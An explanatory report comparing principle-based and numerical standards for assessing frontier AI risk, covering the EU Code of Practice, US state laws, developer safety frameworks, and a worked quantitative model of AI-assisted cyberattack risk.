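# Own-method or uniform quantitative standards for frontier AI risk assessment, and how consistently regulators apply them

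## What a quantitative standard can fix and what it can leave open

Frontier AI developers are companies that train general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Governments at first relied mostly on voluntary promises from these companies, but some now require them by law to assess how their models could contribute to severe harm, for instance by helping someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. The assessment informs the decision to release the model, hold it back, or add more safeguards.

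A regulator that wants risk assessed in numbers can set one of two kinds of standard. A principle-based standard states the result or quality that an assessment must reach and leaves the method to the developer. A prescriptive quantitative standard fixes the metric, method, inputs or threshold in numbers, the same for every developer. The choice between them is still open. The EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and the commitments that developers made at the 2024 Seoul summit all call for risk assessments, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) finds that they leave most of the method undefined.

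### Risk, hazard and capability

The usual starting point for putting a number on risk is a definition by two American risk analysts. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, reduced the subject to three questions. What can go wrong? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? The analyst answers with a list. Each line holds a scenario $s_i$, its probability $p_i$ and the damage $x_i$, and the complete list is the risk:

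$$R = \{(s_i, p_i, x_i)\}, \quad i = 1, 2, \dots, N$$

Risk in this sense differs from hazard, which is only a source of danger. In Kaplan and Garrick's example, the ocean is a hazard to anyone who crosses it, but the risk is great in a rowboat and small on the Queen Elizabeth, because the ship is a safeguard. Product-safety standards use a similar idea. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) explains that ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people. The general management standard ISO 31000 instead defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, including welcome effects. A law that uses the word "risk" without defining it therefore leaves open which sense applies.

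An AI model that can write working attack code is a hazard. How much harm follows depends on who gets access to it, whom they attack and how good the defences are. To estimate that harm, an analyst needs a risk model (not the AI model itself), which describes the steps from a hazard to a harm and attaches a probability and a size of loss to them. The result is a risk estimate, such as the expected harm per year or the yearly probability of a stated event. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) argues that scores on capability tests are inputs to a risk model, not its output. For example, a score of 60% on a hacking test is not enough to work out how many hospitals will lose their computer systems next year.

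Touzet and colleagues find, however, that publicly available attempts to estimate AI risk mostly measure what models can do. Developers then act on capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that trigger safeguards without any estimate of the resulting harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades the frameworks in which developers publish how they assess severe risks and what they do when a model reaches a threshold. One framework scored 0% on whether it expresses its risk tolerance fully in numbers. Its "high" threshold covers capabilities that "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm". It mentions millions of deaths elsewhere, which gives some idea of severity, but it attaches no probability to any of its risks.

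### The five parts of a standard

A standard for risk estimates has five parts that its drafters can fix or leave to the developer: the harm to be measured, the metric, the method, the input data and the threshold.

A standard needs to specify whether developers report the total expected harm or only the harm their model adds, as well as whether to count deaths or money. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year to extort hospitals, 2% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. The expected loss is $20 million a year. With help from a new AI model, the success rate rises to 3% and the expected loss to $30 million. The developer could report the risk as the full $30 million or as the $10 million that the model adds. The second figure measures uplift, the increase in attackers' success, speed or number that is due to access to an AI model. If the regulator's limit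 is $20 million, the model fails on the first figure and passes on the second, although the facts are the same.

Expected value is a common choice of metric. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a textbook chapter for engineers, explains it as probability multiplied by consequences, with a unit such as euros a year. Kaplan and Garrick thought this misleading and preferred to say that risk is probability *and* consequence. Few regulators would treat a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of losing $10 billion the same as a certain loss of $10 million every year, though both have an expected value of $10 million a year.

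Kaplan and Garrick wanted to see the whole risk curve, which gives, for every size of damage, the probability of at least that much. Because the analyst is also unsure of the probabilities, they used a family of curves, one for each level of confidence. Suppose an analyst's best estimate is that an event happens once in 10,000 years, and the analyst is 90% confident that it happens no more often than once in 1,000 years. Against a limit of once in 5,000 years, the best estimate passes and the cautious one fails. A standard that sets a frequency limit without specifying which estimate counts has therefore only partly defined its metric. Kaplan and Garrick accepted that the curves can be reduced to a single number, but with a great loss of information. A regulator who wants a clear pass-or-fail limit probably has to accept that loss, and is better off choosing what to lose than leaving the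 choice to each developer.

The method covers everything between the inputs and the result. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* compares two current proposals for AI, one built on scenarios and the other on a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked variables in which the probability of each depends on the ones that feed into it. Drafters could prescribe one of these in full, or only a few important steps. One such step is how to treat events that depend on one another. Touzet and colleagues use the example of phishing, where attackers learn from their first hundred failures, so an analyst who treats the attempts as independent will underestimate the chance that one gets through. Another step is how to account for scenarios that nobody has thought of. Kaplan and Garrick add an "other" category to the list of scenarios and give it its own probability. Where the standard leaves this open, one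 developer will make such an allowance and another will enter nothing, both in good faith.

The method also does not have to be numerical throughout. The UK's National Risk Register, which ranks national threats such as pandemics and cyberattacks, sorts likelihood and impact into scored bands and plots them on a grid. Touzet and colleagues argue for quantification in AI mainly because numbers are easier to compare, combine and check against later evidence. They do not claim that numerical estimates are more accurate, and they warn that people give precise-looking figures too much weight.

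The same method gives different answers when the input data differ. There is little history of AI-assisted disasters to count, and often little data on how frequently the same attacks succeed without AI, which is the baseline for measuring uplift. Analysts fill these gaps with expert judgement. A standard can let the developer choose the experts and baselines, or it can fix some of them, for example by publishing a figure for the number of attacks on hospitals each year that every developer must use.

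A risk threshold is the level of estimated risk above which the developer must take a stated action, such as withholding a release. Better engineering can produce a method for estimating risk, but it cannot set the threshold. Kaplan and Garrick argue that no risk is acceptable in isolation, and that people accept one only for the benefits that come with it and because they have no cheaper or safer way to get them. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems statistically, accordingly treats the acceptable failure rate as a public decision that neither engineers nor companies can make. Its model is aviation's threshold for catastrophic failure, $10^{-9}$ (one in a billion) per hour of flight. The event and the hour of flight make up the metric, and the number has no definite meaning without them. The paper reports that no major jurisdiction has yet set an acceptable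 failure rate for high-risk AI. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) likewise finds no widely agreed criteria for when an AI risk becomes intolerable.

### From "70 miles an hour" to "a reasonable speed"

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, use speed limits to explain the difference between rules and principles. A limit of 70 miles an hour is a rule, so drivers know beforehand what it permits and the police need only a measuring device to check compliance. "Drive at a reasonable speed" is a principle, which the driver has to interpret and an official later judges case by case. Schuett and colleagues place each requirement separately on a scale between the two, because a single regime can be strict about one matter and loose about another.

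Montana has regulated speed both with and without a numerical limit. In March 1996, state law set no number and required only that drivers go no faster than was "reasonable and proper" under the conditions. That month a highway patrol officer followed Rudy Stanko's new sports car for about eight miles at a steady 85 miles an hour, on a dry and almost empty road, and gave him a ticket. The Montana Supreme Court's *State of Montana v. Rudy Stanko* (1998) records that the officer considered 85 unreasonable there but offered no opinion on what speed would have been reasonable. The state's Attorney General could not name a speed either. He confirmed that about 190 officers were each using their own judgement, with no specific guidelines on the speed at which a violation began. The court struck down the speed clause as too vague.

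The old law was not equally vague throughout, though. It listed the inputs in some detail. What it lacked, as the court observed, was any indication of how to weigh them. A later text of the same section, the Montana Legislature's *61-8-303. Speed restrictions*, contains numerical limits, and the two versions differ on all five parts:

| Part of the standard | "Reasonable and proper" speed | Later numerical limit |
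|---|---|---|
| Harm | Danger to the life, limb, property or other rights of road users | None named in the limit itself |
| Metric | Speed, in no particular unit | Miles an hour |
| Method | None; driver and officer weigh the factors | Compare the speed with the limit |
| Input data | Traffic, brakes, vehicle weight, grade and width of the road, surface, view ahead | Speed, type of road, day or night |
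| Threshold | "Reasonable and proper" | 70 by day and 65 by night on ordinary highways |

The numerical speed limit sets an exact metric and threshold but contains no estimate of harm. Speed is a proxy for danger, much as a capability score is a proxy for risk, so a rule can be quantitative without setting a standard for risk estimates. The later Montana text also keeps the principle that drivers below the limit must still slow to whatever is "reasonable and prudent" in the conditions.

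The court's ruling should not carry over to AI, because it concerned a criminal statute that applied to every motorist in the state. Frontier AI developers are large companies that can ask their regulator what it wants, and Schuett and colleagues assume they can handle some legal uncertainty.

### Three kinds of inconsistency

If a regulator in one country clears an AI model and a regulator in another blocks a very similar one, the difference could come from the firms, the written criteria or the officials who applied them.

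Firms can reach different numbers for the same risk. Kaplan and Garrick held that two rational people with identical evidence must assess a risk identically. Under that ideal, firms' numbers would differ only because of different evidence or error. In practice, as Touzet and colleagues point out, quantifying a risk always takes some judgement, if only about which simplifying assumptions to make. A difference can also be justified by what each firm knows. Kaplan and Garrick mention a man in Los Angeles who saw no risk in reaching into his mailbox because he did not know that someone had put a rattlesnake in it. Similarly, a developer that has tested its model more thoroughly than a competitor may be right to report a higher figure.

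Regulators can also set different criteria. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has taken more than $10^{25}$ computing operations, while an American executive order of 2023, since revoked, set its reporting threshold at $10^{26}$. A model trained with $5 \times 10^{25}$ operations would exceed the EU threshold but not the American one, even if everyone agreed on its capabilities. These thresholds determine only which models get closer scrutiny. Schuett and colleagues describe computing power as a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. Such differences can be deliberate, since two countries may weigh the benefits of AI differently, and better risk models would not remove them.

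Supervisors can also apply the same criterion differently. A supervisor is the body, or the official in it, that reviews a firm's assessment and decides whether it satisfies the rule. Montana's 190 officers had that job for speed. Schuett and colleagues expect supervisors to have a lot of discretion under principles and little under rules. That sounds broadly right, but supervisors keep some discretion even when the rule is a number. An officer can choose not to ticket a driver going 74 where the limit is 70, and a supervisor with a firm threshold still has to decide whether the experts behind a developer's estimate were reliable. The Montana case shows only that uneven treatment was possible. The opinion has no figures on the speeds at which different officers wrote tickets, and the two successive juries that tried Stanko both convicted him.

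Comparing firms, criteria and supervisors requires three different tests. Comparing firms requires giving several of them the same reference case, a fully specified example that each assesses separately. Comparing criteria only requires reading the regulators' texts side by side. Comparing supervisors requires giving several of them the same file. If two officials reach different verdicts on two different companies' files, this doesn't show whether the officials are consistent, because the companies and the evidence also differ.

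## What current frontier AI rules ask developers to quantify

Few legal texts on frontier AI exist so far. The EU has the most detailed one. California, New York and Illinois have passed shorter laws, and South Korea has its own. All of them require developers to assess severe risks, but none requires a numerical estimate of those risks or sets a probability of catastrophe above which a developer must hold a model back.

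### The EU Code of Practice

The EU AI Act is short on detail. Article 55, quoted in *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them with tools "reflecting the state of the art" and to assess and mitigate "systemic risks". The think tank interface says this breadth is deliberate, because very specific rules for a fast-moving technology can be obsolete before anyone applies them. European standards bodies would normally supply the missing detail, but they can take years. Experts instead drafted the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), whose Safety and Security chapter turns the Act's duties into ten commitments.

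Signing the Code is voluntary. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that developers can use it to show compliance with the Act, though under the Code's own terms, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026) reported 29 signatories in February 2026, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Meta declined to sign and xAI signed only the safety chapter, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), but the Act still applies to both companies. Its duties for general-purpose AI models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

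A developer that follows the Code first lists the risks its model could pose. Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, loss of human control over the model, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. The developer must also look for other risks, in categories from public health to fundamental rights. For each risk, it writes scenarios, models the risk, estimates it and decides whether it is acceptable. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must add safeguards and reassess the model before going ahead.

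Measure 3.3 requires "at least state-of-the-art risk modelling methods" that build on the scenarios and use the evidence gathered, but it doesn't name a method. The glossary defines risk modelling as a structured process for specifying the pathways by which a risk might materialise. Under that definition, a careful written account of how a terrorist might use the model would count, even if it gave no probability for any step.

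Measure 3.4 requires the developer to estimate both the probability and the severity of harm, but the estimate can be in words. The European Commission's text gives three examples of an acceptable format: a single label such as "moderate", a pair of labels such as "unlikely" and "high", or a percentage range paired with a range in euros. Suppose two developers both believe that their model has a 2% yearly chance of enabling an attack that costs €500 million. If one reports "unlikely, high impact" and the other reports "1–5%, €100 million to €1 billion", both have complied. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can calculate from the second report that the expected loss is between €1 million and €50 million a year, but it can't calculate such a range from the first.

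Under Measure 4.1, the Code requires the tiers that a developer uses to decide whether a risk is acceptable to be "measurable". The developer must define them by what the model can do and may add risk estimates. *Global AI Governance Overview* therefore overstates the requirement when it says the Code mandates "quantitative risk indicators". A developer can estimate a risk under Measure 3.4 and still set a tier's threshold at a test score. It must consider the estimate when deciding whether the risk is acceptable and explain why its tiers keep the risk acceptable, but the Code has no formula connecting the estimate to the tiers.

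The developer also has to leave a safety margin, which should allow for tests that failed to bring out everything the model can do, safeguards that users get around, and how accurate similar assessments have been in the past. The size of the margin only has to be "appropriate". If two companies both treat 80% on a hacking test as dangerous, but one stops at 60% and the other at 78%, each will need to justify its margin, and the AI Office will need a way to judge whether either justification is good enough.

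The Code covers the input data in more detail than the threshold. Testers must draw out the model's abilities with at least as much skill as the relevant attackers could. The developer must also gather evidence from outside the model, for example from incident databases, expert panels and forecasts. But the Code sets no common values, so two developers can start from different figures for how many attacks would happen without AI.

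Elsewhere the drafters did use numbers. They considered 20 business days a suitable minimum for most rounds of model testing. The report to the AI Office must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. A developer has two days to report that its model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure and ten days to report a death. Most of these numbers are easy to check with a calendar or by counting, unlike a one-in-a-million chance of a pandemic.

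The Code does require one real forecast from developers, an estimate of when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that the signatories' taskforce has discussed combining these forecasts into an industry-wide view. That would produce a shared estimate of when a capability will arrive, but not of the harm that follows.

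A developer can skip most of this work if its new model scores no higher than an older "safe reference model" on the relevant benchmarks and the developer sees no materially different scenario or other reason for concern. Any mistake about the older model then carries over to the new one. A model that was on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025 can serve as the reference without having gone through the full process, if the developer knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. This allowance matters little for the most capable new models, which outscore anything from that time.

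### The American state laws and South Korea

The American state laws quantify the size of the harm and leave almost everything else open. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compares SB 53 with other American and international texts. It finds the same approach in every current state bill it examined, with thresholds of 50 to 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

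These figures set only a minimum severity. SB 53 addresses probability through the words "foreseeable and material". Suppose one developer puts the yearly chance that its model contributes to a 60-death attack at 1 in 100, and another puts it at 1 in 100,000. The expected deaths are 0.6 and 0.0006 a year, and the definition doesn't settle whether either risk is material. The minimum also applies to each incident separately, so ten incidents that each kill 40 people and injure nobody else would cause 400 deaths without any of them meeting it.

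CSIS compared nine texts and found that all of them require developers to adopt a safety framework, publish it, assess risks and reduce them. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe in its framework how it defines and assesses its own capability thresholds, and then to comply with that framework. A developer with a cautious framework therefore has a stricter legal duty than a competitor with a lax one.

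New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is similar. The governor signed it in December 2025, and Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026) gives 1 January 2027 as the date it takes effect. The first version would have required developers to use outside evaluators, but the legislature dropped that requirement after strong opposition. California added the same requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final text. In both states, developers only have to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator.

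Illinois kept the requirement for outside audits in SB 315, which CSIS lists as recently approved in a survey that runs to June 2026. The audits become yearly from 2028. An auditor can establish whether a developer followed its framework and whether its records support what it reported. It is harder to audit whether the remaining risk is low enough, because the auditor has no figure to compare it with.

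There is no binding federal equivalent. An executive order of June 2026 set up only a voluntary arrangement for giving the government access to models before release. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers whose models exceed a computing threshold to identify, assess and reduce risks over the model's life, but the Act itself sets no metric or acceptable level for those risks.

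| Part of the standard | EU Code | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Four compulsory risks, plus others that the developer identifies; no minimum size | Deaths above a minimum of 50 to 100, or damage above $1 billion, mainly from weapons, cyberattacks and AI acting with little human control |
| Metric | Probability and severity, in words or numbers | Left to the developer |
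| Method | "State of the art", based on scenarios; no named technique | Left to the developer, who describes it in a public framework |
| Input data | Kinds of evidence and quality of testing; no common values | Left to the developer |
| Threshold | The developer's own capability tiers, with an "appropriate" margin | The developer's own capability thresholds |

The harm row has the largest differences. The EU Code requires developers to assess the risk of a manipulation campaign that swings an election without killing anyone, while SB 53 normally would not cover it. CSIS judges that the EU rules cover more models, risks and harms than any current American state law. The threshold matters most for the release decision, and the EU and American rules treat it in nearly the same way, by leaving it to the company.

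Non-binding instruments have not filled the gap either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) sees a trend towards more standardised approaches to transparency, evaluation and incident reporting in the EU Code, China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 and the G7's reporting framework. It also finds only limited evidence on how well these risk management practices work in the real world.

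### What developers do with the freedom

Biological misuse is a convenient risk for comparing developers because all the main safety frameworks cover it. The table paraphrases the triggers in the early 2025 versions of four frameworks: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and Meta's Frontier AI Framework.

| Developer | Trigger | Who decides |
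|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significant help for people with a basic technical background in making and using a CBRN weapon | The Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive |
| OpenAI | Meaningful help for novices in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Company leadership, with advice from a Safety Advisory Group and oversight by a board committee |
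| Google DeepMind | Significant help for an actor with few resources that substantially raises the ability to cause mass casualties | Internal councils, including the AGI Safety Council |
| Meta | The model would uniquely enable a catastrophic attack scenario, or give significant uplift towards one | Senior leadership |

All four triggers are about uplift, and none contains a probability or an expected loss. They describe the required amount of uplift only in words like "significant" and "meaningful". Suppose a model raises a novice's chance of building a working weapon from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. The tenfold increase sounds significant, but a rise of less than a tenth of a percentage point may not. Two careful teams could therefore report opposite, defensible answers from the same trial.

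Measured uplift also depends on the baseline. OpenAI's baseline is fixed at 2021. If a developer instead compared its model with rival models already available, the measured uplift would shrink each time a competitor released a similar model, even as the total danger grew.

Google DeepMind's early 2025 framework came closer to a number on cyber misuse, with one trigger being assistance that cuts the cost of a high-impact attack by a factor of ten or more. That gives testers something to calculate, but a tenfold saving could lead to many more attacks or hardly any more, depending on whether cost was what held attackers back.

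In *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025) at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative compared the frameworks of these four companies and Microsoft with international risk management standards, and found that several of the basics remain implicit. The companies usually don't define risk. OpenAI states that it means marginal risk, the extra risk compared with a baseline, and others seem to assume the same. Companies also seldom justify their thresholds. Anthropic was among the most explicit, saying it modelled its safety levels loosely on the American biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. This explains why it uses a series of levels, but not why each level starts where it does.

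The weakest step is the one from test results to risk. Ziosi and colleagues found it unclear how the results translate into likelihood and severity, or how a company combines several kinds of evidence. It is also unclear whether a given tier means the same amount of risk in different fields. OpenAI's "high" level could stand for very different expected harms in biology and in cyberattacks. An industry that uses a general criterion, such as deaths per year, can at least compare hazards.

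Whether a framework covers a risk can also depend on whether the risk can be measured. OpenAI includes a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or irreversible. Meta's criteria are similar but don't require the risk to be measurable. Meta's framework could therefore cover a severe risk that OpenAI's excludes because nobody yet knows how to measure it.

These findings concern published documents. Ziosi and colleagues acknowledge that companies may work through some of these questions internally, and a supervisor could find better reasoning in the internal files. Outsiders still have trouble comparing developers. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Risk Tiers* says the variety of approaches has encouraged experiment but made it difficult to see the overall risk and how much each developer contributes to it.

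Companies can also change their frameworks at will. Anthropic comprehensively rewrote its policy in February 2026, and Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Some judgements are still expressed only in words where a number would help. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) describes Mythos 5 without safeguards as able to "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but the company judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Both statements can be true, since an attacker can get a lot of help without making anything novel, but readers have to trust the company on how far that help falls short of the threshold.

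### Who decides what is "state of the art"

Whether frameworks like these satisfy the EU Code depends largely on what "state of the art" means. The glossary defines it as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". Best practice is whatever methods the developers of these models accept as best at the time, so industry acceptance alone doesn't make a method state of the art. The Code doesn't identify any risk modelling method that qualifies, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, found no consensus on which methods do.

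A developer might argue that the state of the art is the most advanced practice in the industry, because developers know their models best and a method that no company has used may not work. The Code gives this view some support, because it recognises that a developer can advance the state of the art by achieving equal or better safety more efficiently. But if industry practice is the measure, capability thresholds with words like "significant" may well be good enough simply because other companies use them.

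Eder, Oueslati and colleagues (2026) argue in *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* that scientific discussion among academics, civil society and independent experts should establish what counts as the state of the art, rather than developers' practice alone. The Future Society's summary of the same title (2026) bases this on the wording of the text. If best practice rests on acceptance by developers, and the state of the art goes beyond best practice, then a wider group has to validate it. This is a persuasive argument against treating the industry's habits as an upper limit. It is less conclusive about who ultimately decides, since the glossary mentions the forefront of research but doesn't specify who should identify it.

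Eder and colleagues propose three criteria for a method. It must be available, meaning technically feasible for developers to adopt. It must be proportionate, balancing effectiveness against burden, with more demanding methods justified where the risk is high or uncertain. And it must be verifiable by people outside the company. If academics published a numerical model of AI-assisted cyberattacks, it could meet all three criteria before any developer had used it. The main obstacle to verification would probably be the experts' guesses used in the model, because outsiders can check how the researchers collected them but not whether they are right.

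Even then, a developer could point out that Measure 3.4 explicitly permits qualitative estimates. The AI Office could reply that the same measure requires state-of-the-art estimation methods, and that a company with a usable probability shouldn't reduce it to "moderate". The wording leaves room for both arguments. A recital partly resolves the conflict by accepting a less advanced method if it can conclusively rule out the risk. A qualitative estimate might then be enough for a model that is clearly too weak to help a bioterrorist, while a model close to that threshold would need a more advanced method.

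The memo recommends that the AI Office assess competing claims and keep a register of methods that qualify. Without such a ruling, developers have to justify their own methods, and the Code requires them to record their reasons and show them to the AI Office on request.

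## How a developer turns evidence into a risk estimate

A developer that wants to report risk as a number rather than a label such as "moderate" has few published methods to choose from. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out a six-step method, which *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* counts among the foundations of the field. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied it to nine kinds of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They published the reasoning behind their baseline figures for one of these, a ransomware attack, which makes it a good example of how the method works.

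### The six steps

The first step is to choose scenarios, each combining an attacker, a target and a type of attack. Even simple lists of these give 560 combinations, so the analysts keep those that have been common, are realistic and are likely to become easier with AI. In the ransomware scenario, a criminal group of about ten people with roughly $1 million breaks into a company of 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in a public-facing web application. The group steals the company's data, encrypts its systems and demands a ransom.

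This choice limits how the final figure can be used. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they favoured familiar attacks and gave up breadth to get enough detail. A regulator's limit would probably cover all AI-enabled cybercrime, so someone has to guess what share of the total this scenario represents. If they guess 5%, a limit of $1 billion becomes $50 million for this scenario.

The second step breaks the scenario into four factors:

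$$\text{expected yearly loss} = N \times A \times P \times D$$

Here $N$ is the number of attackers, $A$ the attempts each makes per year, $P$ the probability that an attempt succeeds and $D$ the damage from a success. The analysts break $P$ down by stage of the attack, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods. Smaller stages are easier to estimate, and they show where attackers get stuck. But experts may imagine a different route through the network at each stage, so the combined result may not match any attack that could really happen.

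In the third step, the analysts estimate the baseline risk without AI. They started with about 700 criminals or groups who rent ransomware from its makers. They assumed that 200 of these were groups of the right size, 80 of those attacked smaller companies, 32 of those both stole and encrypted data, and about 10 of those got in through software flaws. Their range for the final number was 1 to 40. Published figures on how often ransomware attacks involve data theft ran from 30% to 96%, and the analysts assumed that 40% of groups both steal and encrypt data. Assuming 80% would have doubled the estimated number of attackers and the expected loss.

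They had three estimates of the number of attempts: 150 a year based on the group's working capacity, 350 based on past attacks, and 400 based on how often such a group would need a success to stay motivated. They chose 200. The probabilities for most stages of the attack are below, with the low and high values marking the ends of a 90% range.

| Stage of the attack | Low | Most likely | High |
|---|---|---|---|
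| Get in through the flaw | 25% | 60% | 90% |
| Run malicious code | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Gain administrator rights | 25% | 70% | 90% |
| Map the network | 70% | 85% | 95% |
| Move to other computers | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Collect the data | 75% | 90% | 95% |
| Keep control of the malware | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Get the data out | 70% | 85% | 90% |

Multiplying the rates in the middle column gives a success rate of about 8% for the stages before the encryption and the ransom demand. The low column gives 0.2% and the high column 47%. The true rates are unlikely to be at the same extreme at every stage, so the analysts need to work out how likely each combination is, which they do in step six.

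The fourth step is to choose benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, to measure what an AI model can do. The cyber team used two. Cybench has 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities that companies had paid people to find. The analysts ranked the tasks by difficulty. Neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, but the team used them for every factor because it had no suitable test of deception.

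In the fifth step, experts translate the benchmark results into probabilities. They estimate how likely the criminals would be to complete a given stage of the attack if they had an AI model that reliably solves a certain task and all easier ones but usually fails at harder ones. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between them. The experts then discuss their answers and estimate again. The ransomware scenario had ten factors with five benchmark tasks each, so a full set was 50 estimates per expert per round. The team asked 43 cybersecurity experts to take part, and nine agreed.

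Because this takes so long, the team had human experts estimate the effect of AI in only one scenario. For the other eight, it gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 descriptions of five imaginary cybersecurity experts and asked it to answer as each of them. One human expert then checked the answers for implausible values.

The sixth step combines everything. The analysts fit a curve to each expert's answer, showing how plausible that expert finds each possible value. For probabilities they use a Beta distribution, which always stays between 0 and 1 and can lean to either side. For quantities such as the number of attackers, they use a related curve called PERT. If the lowest possible value is $a$, the most likely $m$ and the highest $b$, its mean is

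$$\mu = \frac{a + 4m + b}{6}$$

A Monte Carlo simulation then draws one value from each curve, calculates the expected loss and repeats this many times. Each run takes all its values from the same expert, because someone who is pessimistic about one stage may be pessimistic about the others too. The simulation produces a range of expected losses and shows how plausible each one is.

### What the cyber models found

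Murray and colleagues estimated that the best AI available in October 2025 raised the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest proportional increase was for amateur criminals who send phishing emails to companies. The reason the simulated experts gave was that AI could already write personalised emails and gather information about the victims. Estimated losses were generally higher still for a hypothetical AI model that could solve every task in the benchmarks. No single factor explained the increases across scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the main one.

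In the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, the expected loss went down. One reason the simulated experts gave was that current AI tools can mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. The way the method handles ranges also lowered the estimates. Suppose the baseline number of attackers is most likely 10 but could be anything from 1 to 40. The PERT formula gives a mean of 13.5. If an expert thinks AI makes no difference but gives a range of 8 to 12, the mean falls to 10 and the estimated risk drops by about a quarter. The team found that the simulated experts often narrowed the range in this way, so the two decreases are weak evidence that AI makes these attacks less harmful.

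Human and simulated experts can be compared only on ransomware against smaller companies. Their probability estimates differed by 6% on average and never by more than 15%, but for quantities such as the number of attackers, the simulated experts' figures were up to 70% lower. Because these gaps multiply, if one group's figures for attackers, attempts and damage are each 55% lower than the other's, its expected loss is 11 times smaller. The two groups' estimates of how much AI increased the total risk differed by more than a factor of ten in some cases.

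All nine estimates assume that attackers have full use of the AI model and that defenders don't improve their defences in response. Murray and colleagues left out the probability of getting past the developer's safeguards because determined attackers can currently get around most of them, but they suggest that later versions could include it. A regulator would need to set one rule for how all developers account for safeguards. If one developer assumes that its safeguards stop nine attackers in ten and another assumes that its safeguards stop none, their estimates could differ by a factor of ten for that reason alone.

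The team advises against using its exact numbers for decisions. The comparisons between scenarios may be more useful, but most of them also depend on the simulated experts.

### One attack, two estimates

Even if two developers agree on every probability in a risk model, they can get very different results. Suppose an attack has five steps, criminals attempt it 100 times a year, and each success costs $10 million. Each step succeeds with probability 0.3 without the AI model and 0.4 with it.

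The first developer assumes that the steps are independent, so success at one does not change the probability of success at the others. The probability that all five succeed is $0.3^5 = 0.00243$ without AI and $0.4^5 = 0.01024$ with it. The second developer assumes that the steps all succeed or fail together, so the whole attack has the same probability of success as a single step, 0.3 without AI and 0.4 with it.

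| | Independent steps | Steps that succeed or fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Expected successes a year without AI | 0.24 | 30 |
| Expected successes a year with AI | 1.02 | 40 |
| Expected loss without AI | $2.4 million | $300 million |
| Expected loss with AI | $10.2 million | $400 million |
| Added loss | $7.8 million | $100 million |
| Increase | 4.2 times | 1.33 times |
| Rule 1: total loss of at most $100 million | Pass | Fail |
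| Rule 2: at most double the baseline | Fail | Pass |

Each developer passes one rule and fails the other. The AI model causes a large proportional increase in a small risk if the steps are independent, but a small proportional increase in a large risk if they are correlated. In the correlated case, no AI model could pass Rule 1, even one that gave attackers no help, because the loss is already $300 million without AI. A regulator that wants to control the AI model's contribution would do better to limit the added loss, but the two estimates of that still differ by a factor of nearly 13.

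Either assumption could be reasonable. If each step meets a different defence that fails more or less by chance, the steps will be close to independent. But if some companies have good security teams and others have nobody watching, an attacker who gets through the first step has probably found one of the weak companies and will probably get through the rest.

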